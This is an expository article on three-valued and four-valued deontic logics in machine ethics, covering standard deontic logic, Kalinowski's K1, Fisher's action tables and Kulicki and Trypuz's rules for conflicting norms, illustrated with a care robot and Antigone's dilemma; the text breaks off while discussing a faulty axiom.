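# Three-valued deontic logics in machine ethics

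## Two-valued deontic logic and the actions it leaves undecided

Deontic logic studies which statements about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden follow from others. For instance, if a nurse must return a key by noon, then the nurse may return it by noon and must not keep it longer. Most deontic logics are two-valued, meaning that a sentence such as "keeping the key is forbidden" is either true or false. A three-valued deontic logic adds a third value for actions that seem neither clearly permitted nor clearly forbidden. A few authors have proposed such logics for machines that must judge their own actions.

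Their proposals belong to machine ethics, which *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) describes as a field that explores the prospects of implementing ethics in machines. Care robots are a common example. McKnight's, a news outlet for the care industry, reported that the researchers Susan and Michael Anderson built a pill-dispensing robot that accepts a patient's refusal of a scheduled painkiller, because skipping it does no harm, but can report a refusal of insulin the patient needs. Robohub, a robotics website, similarly asked its readers what rules a robot should follow when its user, an elderly woman called Annie, refuses her prescribed medicine.

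*Prohibitions in Machines Ethics* (Blackson 2019) starts from the idea that we want machines whose actions are never wrong. A machine that never acts meets this standard trivially, so the problem arises only for machines that make and carry out plans. Blackson imagines such a machine on a bridge above a runaway train. Its two available plans are to ignore the danger to five people on the track and to throw a bystander in front of the train. The machine works out the consequences of each plan and checks them against a prohibition on killing innocent bystanders. The second plan violates the prohibition, so the machine rejects that plan. Such a rule is attractive partly because anyone can read it beforehand and cite it afterwards as the reason the machine rejected the plan.

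The approach is still in use. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) encodes laws for robots as rules marked permitted, obligated or forbidden, in a logic that allows exceptions. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) applies similar labels to an action together with its purpose, so that a machine can do the right thing for the right reason. In both cases, the designer needs to know what the labels mean and how they relate to one another.

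### Standard deontic logic

The usual starting point is standard deontic logic (SDL), which grew out of a 1951 paper by the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. That paper, *Deontic Logic* (reprinted in 1956), takes permission as its one undefined notion. An act is forbidden if it is not permitted, and obligatory if its omission is forbidden. Von Wright called an act indifferent if both the act and its omission are permitted, as with smoking in a smoking compartment. By "act" he meant a type of action, such as theft, rather than a particular instance of it.

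Later logicians mostly began from obligation and applied it to whole sentences. Write O*p* for "it is obligatory that *p*". Then *p* is permitted (P*p*) when O¬*p* is false, and forbidden when O¬*p* is true, where ¬ means "not". McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, a survey of the field, set out the axioms that SDL adds to ordinary propositional logic:

- K: O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*)
- D: O*p* → P*p*

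Under axiom K, if a conditional and its antecedent are both obligatory, so is its consequent. Suppose a robot must hand over a pill, and it is also obligatory that if the robot hands over the pill, it logs it. Then the robot must log the pill. Under axiom D, everything obligatory is permitted, or equivalently, nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. SDL also has a rule that makes every logical truth obligatory. Von Wright did not accept this rule, but most logicians tolerate it as a technical convenience.

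SDL interprets these formulas using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Some worlds are acceptable under the norms in force. A sentence is obligatory if it is true in all acceptable worlds, forbidden if it is true in none, and permitted if it is true in at least one. D holds because SDL assumes there is always at least one acceptable world. If *p* and ¬*p* were both obligatory, both would have to be true in that world, which is impossible.

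We can sort actions into classes by asking whether doing an action is obligatory and whether not doing it is obligatory. Each question has a yes-or-no answer.

| O*p* | O¬*p* | Class of *p* |
|---|---|---|
| true | false | obligatory |
| false | true | forbidden |
| false | false | optional |
| true | true | none: D rules this out |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) calls this scheme the traditional threefold classification and shows that it rests almost entirely on D. Propositional logic guarantees that every action falls into at least one class, and D prevents an action from being both obligatory and forbidden. SDL therefore already has three classes of action with only two truth values, so the existence of actions that are neither obligatory nor forbidden is not enough reason to add a third value.

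One possible reason is computation. It would be convenient to calculate the status of a complex action from the status of its parts, as a truth table does for sentences. Von Wright called "permitted" and "forbidden" the two deontic values and noticed that they do not allow this, because knowing that an act is permitted does not tell us whether its omission is. Splitting permitted acts into obligatory and optional ones solves the problem for omissions, since the omission of an obligatory act is forbidden and the omission of an optional act is optional. But it does not solve the problem for acts joined by "and". I may be free to promise someone a gift or not, and free to give it or not, and still be forbidden to promise it and then not give it. Here two optional acts combine into a forbidden one, but many other pairs of optional acts are permissible together, so no table with a single entry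 for "optional and optional" can get both cases right.

### Weak and strong permission

A different reason for wanting a third value is that real codes of rules can have gaps. For example, a care robot that lives with an elderly patient might follow a written code. The robot must remind the patient to take medicine and must report a missed dose to the nurse. It must keep the patient's health information private if the patient asks. It may play music during the day, and may also leave the music off. The code has no rule on recording visitors, because nobody thought of it.

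Under the definitions above, an action is optional if the code neither requires nor forbids it. This puts recording a visitor, which nobody considered, in the same class as playing a song, which somebody considered and allowed.

Von Wright came to think that his early account of permission had failed to distinguish these cases. In *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter in the Gifford Archives, an act is weakly permitted if it is not forbidden, and strongly permitted if it is not forbidden and is subject to a norm. Roughly, strong permission requires the authority to have considered the act and decided to allow it, although the permission may also follow from other norms the authority has issued. Only strong permission is a norm, since weak permission is just the absence of one.

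The argument for the distinction is that no authority can list every kind of act in advance, because new kinds appear as skills and institutions change. In von Wright's example, nobody could get drunk before people had learned to distil alcohol. I find this persuasive, and it seems to apply especially to machines, whose abilities can change with an update while the rules governing them stay the same.

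*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) gives the example of regulations that allow people to keep cats and also allow them not to, but don't mention bobcats. Under the usual test in legal logic, keeping a cat is strongly permitted because the regulations entail the permission, while keeping a bobcat is only weakly permitted because they entail no prohibition. The paper proposes treating the cat as a case of equal preference and the bobcat as a case of no preference. SDL cannot distinguish strong from weak permission, because its permission operator P requires only that *p* be true in some acceptable world.

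An express permission can also cancel a duty, which a mere gap in the code cannot do. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) points out that in law express permissions often state exceptions to a general prohibition, as when a rule lets someone use personal data that is otherwise protected. In *Permissive and Regulative Norms in Deontic Logic*, Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre define something as obligatory if it follows from the norms that impose duties and no strong permission allows the opposite.

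Gaps in a code can be filled by adding a rule that permits whatever the code does not forbid. Von Wright calls a code with such a rule closed, and a code with gaps open. The opposite rule, which forbids whatever the code does not permit, can be impossible to follow. Our code permits neither recording a visitor nor refraining from it, so the rule would forbid both, and the robot could not comply. Von Wright avoids this problem by applying the rule only to doing things, not to refraining from them, so the robot must not record. Both defaults are then consistent, but the first permits recording and the second forbids it, and deontic logic does not determine which to adopt. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) accordingly makes the region of acceptable actions for a machine depend partly on its "normative closure defaults".

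Logicians of action also use "strong permission" in a second sense, which doesn't depend on whether anyone wrote the permission down. *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (Shi, 2024) explains that an action is weakly permitted if it is *possible* to do it while meeting all normative demands, and strongly permitted if doing it *necessarily* meets them. Giving the patient a painkiller is weakly permitted, because the prescribed dose breaks no rule, but it is not strongly permitted, because an overdose is also a way of giving a painkiller.

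### Four ways to be undecided

We can use the care robot example to distinguish four situations in which one might call an action "undecided". They require quite different responses.

SDL handles neutrality easily. Suppose the patient has no preference, and the robot must choose which song to play. The code allows the robot to play any song or leave it out, so each song is optional and the robot can pick at random. The only complication is that "optional" and "indifferent" mean different things, although deontic logicians have often treated them as the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a faculty meeting where attendance is optional but still matters. Volunteering for a risky good deed is a more striking case. Playing a lonely patient's favourite song might also be optional and still better than silence. When an author introduces a "neutral" value, it helps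 to check which of the two meanings the author intends.

Recording a visitor is a normative gap in the original code. The encyclopedia gives the similar example of a website that stored people's search data before any law dealt with it. SDL does not allow such gaps, because it has a theorem that everything is obligatory, optional or forbidden. One can describe the gap without a third truth value by adding an operator for "according to the code". It is then true that recording is not obligatory according to the code, not optional according to the code and not forbidden according to the code. To fill the gap, however, someone still has to write a new rule or adopt a default. Choosing at random, which was fine for the songs, would be a poor substitute.

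A normative conflict arises when rules make incompatible demands. Suppose the patient misses a dose and asks the robot to keep this private. One rule requires the robot to tell the nurse and another forbids it. In SDL this is a contradiction by axiom D, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a robot that reasoned this way could derive any verdict. A conflict leaves the action undecided when neither duty outweighs the other. If the missed dose is insulin, however, many people would say that the duty to report overrides the patient's request, just as the duty to take a choking child to hospital overrides a lunch appointment.

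Finally, an action can be undecided because of uncertainty. Suppose the code now fills the gap: the robot may record a visitor who has consented and must not record one who has not. A visitor arrives, and the robot has no information about consent. The code is complete and consistent, and this recording is in fact either permitted or forbidden, but the robot lacks the fact about the visitor that determines which. Likewise, von Wright's original paper lists "undecided" among the concepts of knowledge, next to "verified" and "falsified", and not among the concepts of obligation.

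Asking the visitor may supply the missing fact, but sometimes that fact depends on what somebody else is about to do. In Shi's example, a factory may discharge any amount of a pollutant into a river as long as the fish survive. More than 100 grams a day in total will kill them, and a second factory upstream may discharge up to 60. The first factory's limit is 100 grams if the permission covers every amount that *could* leave the fish alive, but 40 if it covers only amounts that *guarantee* their survival. Between those limits, whether the fish survive depends on the other factory, and the wording of the rule does not settle who bears the risk.

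Uncertainty can also be moral, in which case the facts may be clear but the right moral view or verdict is not. The robot's designers might know exactly who consented to what and still disagree about whether recording guests in a private home is acceptable, and asking the visitor would not settle their disagreement.

### Where a third value can go

Authors who propose a third value attach it to different things, which explains much of their apparent disagreement. It can be attached to at least three things.

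The third value can be the status of an action. Each action type then has a deontic value, such as obligatory, neutral or forbidden, and the logic operates on these values directly, as in the system of the Polish logician Jerzy Kalinowski. Sentences about actions can still be two-valued. For example, "playing this song is neutral" is true and "playing this song is forbidden" is false.

Alternatively, the third value can be a truth value, so that the sentence "recording this visitor is forbidden" is neither true nor false. Whether this makes sense depends on how the sentence is used. Someone in authority can use "You may park here for one hour" to grant permission, and a passerby can use the same words to report a permission that already exists. Åqvist (2008), following the philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin, calls the prescription a norm and the report a norm-proposition.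 Many philosophers hold that norms are neither true nor false; von Wright, in another chapter in the Gifford Archives, takes this view of the laws of the state. Norm-propositions, however, are true or false. For example, "The code forbids recording visitors" is false if the code has no such rule. The same holds when norms conflict. McNamara and Prakken report Alchourrón's argument that one must be able to give a consistent description of an inconsistent set of norms. So the case for a third truth value has to concern sentences about what is really forbidden, not sentences about what the code contains, and even the former may have a two-valued translation.

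The last place is the output of a decision procedure. A program that checks the robot's plans might return "proceed", "refuse" or "ask first", but three outputs do not require three truth values. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) describes deontic systems as producing decisions of the form "permitted/forbidden/obligatory", in contrast to its own method, which computes a degree of compliance as a number. SDL can supply all three of those decisions with two truth values. "Ask first" can also be the sensible output when the code settles the matter and the robot merely lacks a fact, as with the visitor's consent. A third output can also appear for purely computational reasons. Stenseke finds that most of the problems that ethical theories pose are intractable for computers, meaning that the time needed to solve them grows too quickly as they get larger. A robot that has to answer within a second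 may therefore need an output for "no verdict yet", even if every question it faces has a definite answer.

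## Three values for actions in Kalinowski and Fisher

The first logic with a third value for actions, now called K1, is nearly as old as von Wright's paper. Jerzy Kalinowski set it out in a 1951 dissertation and published it in 1953. According to *A Note on the Adequacy of Jerzy Kalinowski's K1 Logic* (Kulicki, 2014), von Wright later counted Kalinowski, Oskar Becker and himself as the founders of modern deontic logic.

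Kalinowski divided actions into good, neutral and bad. The good actions are the obligatory ones and the bad actions are the forbidden ones, so the letters o, n and f can stand for the three values, although g, n and b also appear in the sources. In the table below, ᾱ means not doing α, P(α) means that α is weakly permitted (not forbidden), and F(α) means that α is forbidden.

| α | ᾱ | P(α) | O(α) | F(α) |
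|---|---|---|---|---|
| o | f | true | true | false |
| n | n | true | false | false |
| f | o | false | false | true |

Only actions have three values here, and sentences about them still have two. Kalinowski took the idea of using three values from Jan Łukasiewicz's three-valued logic, which has the values 0, ½ and 1. Trypuz (2004), in *Spór o wartość logiczną norm* ("The dispute over the truth value of norms"), marks the action values with an asterisk to distinguish them from truth and falsity.

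Unlike many philosophers, Kalinowski held that norms themselves are true or false. Trypuz explains that, on this view, a norm states a relation between an agent and an action, for example that a citizen ought to pay taxes. The norm is true if the relation holds, either because of the nature of things, which Kalinowski traced to a Creator, or because a competent authority has properly enacted a law. The table doesn't depend on this metaphysics, so a designer could take the values from a robot's written code and calculate in the same way.

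K1 adds one axiom to propositional logic: ¬P(ᾱ) → P(α). In words, if omitting an action isn't permitted, then doing it is. Since Kalinowski defines O(α) as ¬P(ᾱ), this is axiom D of SDL in another notation. It holds in every row of the table. If α is o, then ᾱ is f, so ᾱ is not permitted but α is. If α is n or f, then ᾱ is permitted, so ¬P(ᾱ) is false and the axiom holds trivially.

Kalinowski asserted that the axiom and the table yield the same theorems but did not prove it. The claim is slightly surprising because nothing in the axiom suggests three values. Kulicki's proof uses a method of the Swedish logician Sören Halldén. A sentence expresses each value: O(α) for o, F(α) for f, and N(α) for n, which means that both α and ᾱ are permitted. Any assignment of values to actions can therefore be described in the language of K1. Kulicki shows that if a formula is true under an assignment, K1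 can prove that the description of that assignment implies the formula. K1 can also prove that every action is obligatory, neutral or forbidden, so it can prove, case by case, any formula that is true under all assignments.

A program could check such formulas with the method in Ciuciura (2017), *Deontic Paradoxes and Tableau System for Kalinowski's Deontic Logic K1*. The method assumes that a formula is false and looks for a contradiction. For example, if it were false that "if α is forbidden, not doing α is obligatory", α would be f and ᾱ would be n or f. But ᾱ can be n or f only if α is n or o, and no action has two values.

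### What "neutral" means

As Kulicki and Trypuz report in *Doing the right things*, Kalinowski thought that every particular act is either good or bad, but he gave three values to types of action. A good type is good in all circumstances, a bad type is bad in all circumstances, and a neutral type is good in some and bad in others. So "neutral" here means something close to "mixed", not "optional" or "indifferent".

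There are good reasons for a logic of this kind to deal with types. In *How to build a deontic action logic*, Kulicki and Trypuz point out that a driver must help at a particular accident because helping accident victims is always obligatory, not because a legislator foresaw this driver and this victim. Negation and choice also require types, since neither "not turning left" nor "turning left or turning right" picks out one particular act. A driver can do each in many ways.

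This creates a problem for a machine, however. The care robot, for example, may record only visitors who consent. Recording a visitor is then good in some circumstances and bad in others, so the type is n and counts as permitted in the table. If a visitor refuses, recording that visitor would be bad, but a robot that looks up "recording a visitor" still gets the answer "permitted". This answer is correct for the type, because P(α) means only that α is not *always* bad. A robot that acted on it here would nevertheless fall short of Blackson's standard that a machine's actions should never be wrong.

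The obvious remedy is to describe the action more narrowly. "Recording a visitor who has refused" is always bad, so it is f, and the robot will reject it. But this has an odd result for visitors who consent. If recording them is never bad, it must always be good, since every particular act is good or bad. That makes it obligatory, so the robot would have to record every visitor who consents.

Playing a harmless song raises the same difficulty. If playing the song is never bad, the robot must play it. Kalinowski's theory does not allow for a particular act that one may either do or not do, which is probably what most people would take "neutral" to mean. A designer can keep the table and drop the principle that every particular act is good or bad. The value n then covers both mixed types and harmless options, and the robot has to determine which one applies.

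### Fisher's tables for "and" and "or"

K1 has only one operation on actions, negation. In 1961 Mark Fisher added two more: α ⊓ β, doing α and β together, and α ⊔ β, choosing between them. The order of the two actions makes no difference, so six rows cover both tables.

| Values of α and β | α ⊓ β (both) | α ⊔ β (choice) |
|---|---|---|
| o, o | o | o |
| o, n | o | o |
| o, f | f | o |
| n, n | n | n |
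| n, f | f | f |
| f, f | f | f |

The two columns differ only in the third row. A combination of actions is forbidden if any part is forbidden, otherwise obligatory if any part is obligatory, and neutral if all parts are neutral. Choices follow the same rule, except that an obligatory option takes priority over a forbidden one. Negation links the two operations, since choosing between α and β has the same value as not omitting both.

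Suppose that reminding the patient to take a pill is o, playing music is n, and revealing the patient's illness to a visitor is f. Reminding the patient while playing music is then o ⊓ n = o. Reminding the patient in words that reveal the illness to the visitor is o ⊓ f = f, and adding music leaves it at f. A choice between playing music and revealing the illness is n ⊔ f = f. The robot can work out the value in one pass, however long the description is.

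This speed has a drawback, which is clearest in the row for two neutral actions. Two medicines can be harmless separately but dangerous together. If giving each one is n, then giving both is also n, and so permitted. The promised gift raises the same problem.

The row for o and n also causes trouble. Reminding the patient with music is obligatory, as we have seen. But not playing music is also n, so reminding the patient *without* music is obligatory too, and the robot can't do both at once. Kulicki and Trypuz later proposed a reading of ⊓ that helps here, in the conference volume *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Roy, Tamminga and Willer, eds., 2016). They treat ⊓ as aggregation, which joins two descriptions of the same action. On this reading, if a particular reminder is also a musical performance, the table gives the overall value of that act, which need not imply a separate duty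 to sing.

As Kulicki and Trypuz say, the least obvious entry is the one under which combining an obligatory action with a forbidden one is forbidden. Their later systems have other rules for such conflicts.

### Åqvist's axioms

Fisher's calculus received its axioms in 1963 from Lennart Åqvist. According to the paper in the volume by Roy and colleagues, Åqvist's system has ten axioms in addition to propositional logic. Three of them are stated directly:

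- O(α) → P(α)
- P(α) ∧ O(β) → O(α ⊓ β)
- P(α) ∧ P(β) → P(α ⊓ β)

The first is axiom D again. The second makes a combination obligatory if one part is obligatory and the other permitted. The third makes any two permitted actions permitted together, which generalizes the problem of the two medicines.

Åqvist obtained the other seven axioms by turning laws about sentences into laws about permitted actions. For example, *p* ∧ *q* → *p* becomes P(α ⊓ β) → P(α), meaning that if doing both things is permitted, so is doing the first. This works only for some laws. *p* → (*p* ∨ *q*) would become P(α) → P(α ⊔ β), which is false in Fisher's table when α is neutral and β is forbidden.

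Kulicki and Trypuz give a simpler set of five axioms for negation and ⊓, with some rules for treating descriptions such as α ⊓ β and β ⊓ α as the same. By the first axiom, nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. By the second and third, a combination is forbidden if and only if one of its parts is. By the fourth, a combination is obligatory if one part is obligatory and the other permitted, and by the fifth, it is obligatory only if at least one part is. They prove that these axioms yield exactly the formulas that are always true in the tables, using a method of Halldén's that Åqvist had already applied to Fisher's calculus. The logic is therefore sound and complete, but this doesn't make the entries in the tables right.

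### Ross's paradox

Fisher's table for choice leads to Ross's paradox, named after the Danish philosopher Alf Ross. Suppose you must post a letter and must not burn it. Posting is o and burning is f, so "posting or burning" is o ⊔ f = o. You therefore also have a duty to post the letter or burn it, and burning it seems to fulfill that duty.

The result would be the same if burning were not forbidden, because o ⊔ β is o whatever the value of β. The formula O(α) → O(α ⊔ β) is therefore always true in Fisher's calculus. SDL has the same problem, as Ciuciura shows. Since *p* → (*p* ∨ *q*) is a logical truth, it is obligatory, and axiom K then gives O*p* → O(*p* ∨ *q*). In Ciuciura's example, Grandma should love her grandchildren, so she should love her grandchildren or kill her noisy neighbour.

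Fengkui Ju and Jan van Eijck, also in the volume by Roy and colleagues, find the same formula in their own logic and do not regard it as a problem. In their defence, burning the letter is still forbidden, so anyone who burns it does wrong. A robot that checks each option separately would therefore be safe. But a robot that receives only the instruction "post or burn", without the values of the two actions, could burn the letter and report that it had done its duty. The danger is greater if ⊔ means a free choice, as Kulicki and Trypuz interpret it.

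The entry is also hard to reconcile with Kalinowski's idea of neutrality. "Posting or burning" covers all acts of posting, which are good, and all acts of burning, which are bad, so it is a mixed type and should be n. By the same reasoning, a choice between an obligatory and a neutral action should be n, where Fisher has o, and so should a choice between a neutral and a forbidden one, where Fisher has f. Kulicki and Trypuz get n in all three cases when they embed Kalinowski's logic in a Boolean algebra of actions. With these entries, the duty to post the letter no longer implies a duty to post it or burn it.

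In *Doing the right things*, Kulicki and Trypuz appear to make a mistake about a weaker formula, O(α) → P(α ⊔ β). They compare Fisher's calculus with two systems of their own and list the formula as valid only in their four-valued one. But it is also valid in Fisher's calculus, because if α is o, then α ⊔ β is o, and everything obligatory is permitted. A misprint in the table for choice can't explain the discrepancy, because the link with ⊓ gives the same result. If α is o, then ᾱ is f, so omitting both is f, and not omitting both is o. The formula fails only in their other system, where a choice between an obligatory and a forbidden action may be forbidden. The stronger formula O(α) → O(α ⊔ β) does distinguish Fisher's calculus from the four-valued system, since it holds in Fisher's calculus but fails in the four-valued one.

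### Kalinowski's doubts

Ross's paradox can't arise in K1, because K1 has no way to write "α or β". Ciuciura notes that several other well-known paradoxes of deontic logic disappear for the same reason. This is an easy way to avoid them, but Kalinowski had an argument for keeping the language small. Kulicki and Trypuz report that in a 1972 book he called Fisher's tables "natural" but was very sceptical that theories richer than his own would be useful.

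Żełaniec (2015) reports in *On the Usefulness of the Kripke-Principle in Applied Deontic Logic* that Kalinowski thought real moral and legal texts do not contain norms with "if" or "or" inside the obligation. A lawyer would understand "if the patient misses a dose, the robot must report it", where the condition stands outside the duty. But Kalinowski thought the lawyer would not have come across a norm of the form "it is obligatory that if A is done, B is done". He admitted that nobody had checked every norm and that he might have missed some by chance.

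This is quite plausible for conditionals. Żełaniec agrees that legal codes usually put the condition outside, although it makes some sense to say that everyone always has a duty to return borrowed money, if any. The argument seems much weaker for "or". A warranty can require a shop to repair or replace a faulty product, and a care robot's code could require it to report a missed dose by phone or by message.

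Yet Fisher's calculus can't represent these duties correctly either. The robot need not phone, because it may send a message, and it need not send a message, because it may phone. Each option is therefore n, and n ⊔ n = n, so reporting by one or the other is not obligatory. In Fisher's table, a choice is obligatory only if at least one of the options is obligatory by itself. The calculus therefore can't produce the code's duty to phone or send a message, although it does produce the unwanted duty to post or burn. SDL does better here, since O(*p* ∨ *q*) can be true when O*p* and O*q* are both false. A designer who wants to keep Fisher's tables can treat "reporting the missed dose" as a single basic action with the value o, but the logic then won't represent phoning the nurse as a way of doing it.

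## When one norm requires what another forbids

In Fisher's table, any combination of an obligatory part and a forbidden part is forbidden. Kulicki and Trypuz, in their chapter of the volume by Roy and colleagues, propose three rules for such combinations and build a logic on each. They later applied the rules to self-driving cars.

The entry matters more once ⊓ stands for aggregation, because the table is then used to merge codes. Suppose one code has a rule about actions of type α, another has a rule about actions of type β, and a particular act is of both types. α ⊓ β then describes that act when both codes apply, and its value is the act's overall status. For example, O(α) ∧ N(β) → O(α ⊓ β) means that if one code requires the act and the other is neutral about it, the act is obligatory overall.

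Kulicki and Trypuz give the example of someone whose religion requires attending a service on Sunday. State law allows this, and the employer has no rules about employees' free time. The three values are o, n and n, so attending is obligatory overall and there is no conflict. Then the person's partner wants to go hiking all day. If we count this as a demand, attending the service is o under the religious norm and f under the partner's demand.

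On this reading, the two medicines from the last section are no longer a counterexample. Giving both is a separate act from giving either one, and each code needs its own rule about it. The entry n ⊓ n = n means only that if two codes are neutral about the same act, the act is neutral overall. This reading also means that the tables can't be used to derive the status of a complex plan from the status of its steps, which Fisher intended them to do.

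Kulicki and Trypuz assume that the overall status of an act depends only on the values it gets from the separate codes. They don't claim that this captures all our intuitions about duty. It leaves out, for example, how important each norm is and who issued it, which people often use to settle conflicts. The three rules are for conflicts that can't be settled in these ways.

### Antigone's two options

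The main example comes from Sophocles. Creon, the new ruler of Thebes, has ordered that Polyneices' body be left unburied on the battlefield. Polyneices' sister Antigone believes that divine law requires her to bury him. She breaks one of the two laws whether she buries him or not.

According to Kulicki and Trypuz, burying someone has no deontic value as a mere bodily movement. It gets its values from two further descriptions, "complying with Creon's edict" and "complying with divine law". Both kinds of compliance are obligatory, so both kinds of non-compliance are forbidden.

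| Option | Under Creon's edict | Under divine law |
|---|---|---|
| Burying Polyneices | f | o |
| Not burying Polyneices | o | f |

*Generalizing Deontic Action Logic* (2022) similarly separates classifying an action under concepts from classifying it as obligatory or forbidden. It uses a richer logic that can represent many kinds of normative conflict.

Each row of the table contains an o and an f, which have to be combined into a final judgment. Kulicki and Trypuz want that judgment to be consistent and unambiguous. They think it is impossible to guide Antigone's choice in a genuine dilemma, so their rules assess what she does instead. A machine that judges its own plans would use the same verdicts to choose a plan, and a rule that is reasonable for assessing an agent's actions may be a poor guide for choosing them.

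### Letting the prohibition or the duty win

Two of the rules need only three values. Fisher's pessimistic rule makes an action forbidden if it is obligatory from one point of view and forbidden from another. The optimistic rule makes such an action obligatory.

| Values of α and β | α ⊓ β, pessimistic | α ⊓ β, optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| o, o | o | o |
| o, n | o | o |
| o, f | f | o |
| n, n | n | n |
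| n, f | f | f |
| f, f | f | f |

In both columns, the combination takes the highest-ranked value present. The pessimistic rule ranks the values f, o, n from highest to lowest, and the optimistic rule ranks them o, f, n. A robot can therefore merge any number of codes in any order and get the same result. But the number of duties or prohibitions makes no difference. Under the pessimistic rule, a single prohibition defeats ten duties, and under the optimistic rule, a single duty defeats ten prohibitions.

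The characteristic axioms express the same difference:

- Pessimistic: F(α) → F(α ⊓ β)
- Optimistic: O(α) → O(α ⊓ β)

The pessimistic system has the five axioms already given for Fisher's table. The optimistic system keeps three of them. It replaces the other two with the second formula above and an axiom that makes a combination forbidden if one part is forbidden and the other is not obligatory. Kulicki and Trypuz prove that this system is also sound and complete.

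Under the pessimistic rule, both of Antigone's options are f, so whatever she does is wrong. Kulicki and Trypuz think this captures the tragedy of her situation. Under the optimistic rule, both options are o, so she does something good whether she buries her brother or leaves him unburied.

The pessimistic rule can forbid every option a machine has. Blackson's machine rejects any plan that violates a prohibition, and in Antigone's case even doing nothing violates one. The optimistic rule instead makes both options obligatory, and nobody can carry out both.

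The pessimistic rule works better when some option satisfies every norm. The robot described earlier must remind a patient to take a pill and must not reveal the patient's illness to a visitor. It could give a spoken reminder that reveals the illness, or it could send a silent message. Under the pessimistic rule, the spoken reminder is f and the silent one is o, so the robot sends the message, as it should. Under the optimistic rule, both reminders are o, so the robot has no reason to prefer the silent one. The optimistic rule seems reasonable only when no option satisfies every norm. The table can't show whether such an option exists, because it evaluates one option at a time.

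Both rules also give conflicting values for omissions. We calculated the value of not burying Polyneices from its own two descriptions, but we could instead have derived it from the value of burying him, since omitting a forbidden action is obligatory and omitting an obligatory action is forbidden. Under the pessimistic rule, burying him is f, so not burying him would be o, but the direct calculation gave f. Under the optimistic rule, burying him is o, so not burying him would be f, but the direct calculation gives o.

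Kulicki and Trypuz avoid a contradiction because their logics do not treat the two descriptions as the same action. They mention in a footnote that the two could be equated in a Boolean algebra of actions, with extra axioms stating that Antigone can neither obey both laws nor break both. A programmer would naturally store "do not bury" as the negation of "bury", and could then get two different answers about the same option.

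### Why three values cannot make a conflict neutral

According to the third approach, conflicting norms cancel each other out, so Antigone may do as she likes. Any blame falls on the people who made the norms. Kulicki and Trypuz call this view *in dubio quodlibet*, roughly "when in doubt, anything goes".

The obvious way to implement it is to keep three values and set o ⊓ f = n. This fails for a reason that has nothing to do with ethics. Suppose that a nursing code and a hospital policy both require the robot to report a missed dose, while a privacy agreement with the patient forbids it. The robot can merge the two duties first:

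(o ⊓ o) ⊓ f = o ⊓ f = n

Or it can start with the hospital policy and the privacy agreement, and add the nursing code afterwards:

o ⊓ (o ⊓ f) = o ⊓ n = o

The robot is free to report the dose or not under the first calculation, but must report it under the second. Both calculations use the same three codes, so the operation is not associative, and the verdict depends on the order in which the codes were loaded.

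The argument assumes that o ⊓ n = o, so one could avoid it by rejecting that entry. If we set both o ⊓ n and f ⊓ n to n, the order no longer matters. But then a code that is neutral on a matter would cancel every other code's duties on that matter. In the Sunday example, the employer's lack of interest in employees' free time would release the believer from the duty to attend the service.

The value n represents two situations that need different merging rules. If a code neither requires nor forbids an act, merging its n with a duty should leave the duty unchanged. But n can also result from merging a duty with a prohibition, and adding another duty should not then simply make the act obligatory, because the prohibition still applies.

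### A fourth value for conflict

Kulicki and Trypuz handle such conflicts by keeping the value n for actions that no norm requires or forbids, and adding a separate value, c, for actions that one norm requires and another forbids. They write these values as ⊥ and ⊤, but n and c are easier to remember.

The structure comes from the logician Nuel Belnap, who designed a logic for computers that receive contradictory information. As *Multiple-valued Logics* describes it, the computer gets its facts from several agents, each generally reliable but sometimes wrong. For any statement, agents may have reported that it is true, that it is false, both, or neither. Kulicki and Trypuz replace reports of truth and falsity with duties and prohibitions.

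We can think of the four values as sets of demands. The value o contains the demand to do the action, f contains the demand not to do it, c contains both, and n is empty. We merge two values by pooling their demands.

| ⊓ | n | o | f | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **n** | n | o | f | c |
| **o** | o | o | c | c |
| **f** | f | c | f | c |
| **c** | c | c | c | c |

The order of merging can't matter here, because pooling the same demands always gives the same set. The two duties and one prohibition about the missed dose now give c in either calculation. Omitting an action turns each demand into its opposite, which swaps o and f and leaves n and c unchanged. This also removes the discrepancy about omissions. Burying Polyneices is c, so omitting the burial is c, and calculating the value of not burying him directly also gives c.

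Once an action has the value c (conflict), adding another code cannot change it, because merging codes only adds demands. Even if a hundred codes require the robot to report the dose and only one forbids it, the value is still c.

In this system, O(α) is true only if α has the value o, and F(α) only if it has the value f. Actions with the value n or c count as neutral and are permitted, so Antigone may either bury her brother or leave him unburied. For the two reminders, the system gives a better result than the optimistic rule. The spoken reminder has the value c and the silent one has the value o, so a robot that prefers obligatory actions to merely permitted ones will send the message.

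Calling both values neutral is risky. If the program that calculates values passes on only "permitted", the rest of the robot will treat breaking a patient's confidence the same way as choosing a song. The logic has separate operators for plain neutrality and conflict, so a careful designer can preserve the distinction.

The double meaning of "neutral" also makes the formula O(α) ∧ N(β) → O(α ⊓ β) invalid in this system. The formula, which Kulicki and Trypuz use to explain what ⊓ means, is valid in both three-valued systems. Here, if β is neutral because it has the value c, then α ⊓ β also has the value c and is not obligatory. The formula holds only if N is restricted to plain neutrality, and Kulicki and Trypuz adopt that version as an axiom.

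#### A faulty axiom

Kulicki and Trypuz state that the four-valued system is also sound and complete. They use Kulicki's method for K1, which requires a provable formula for each entry in the tables. They write out the proof for the two three-valued systems and say that the four-valued case is analogous.

As printed, it is not, because one of the axioms is false. Write C(α) for "α has the value c". Axiom 30 is then:

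C(α ⊓ β) → C(α) ∨ C(β) ∨ (O(α) ∧ F(β))

The formula is supposed to list every way in which a combination α ⊓ β can be conflicting. Its right side gives three alternatives: α is conflicting, β is conflicting, or α is obligatory and β is forbidden. It omits the case where α is forbidden (f) and β is obligatory (o). In that case α ⊓ β is conflicting (c), but all three alternatives are false.

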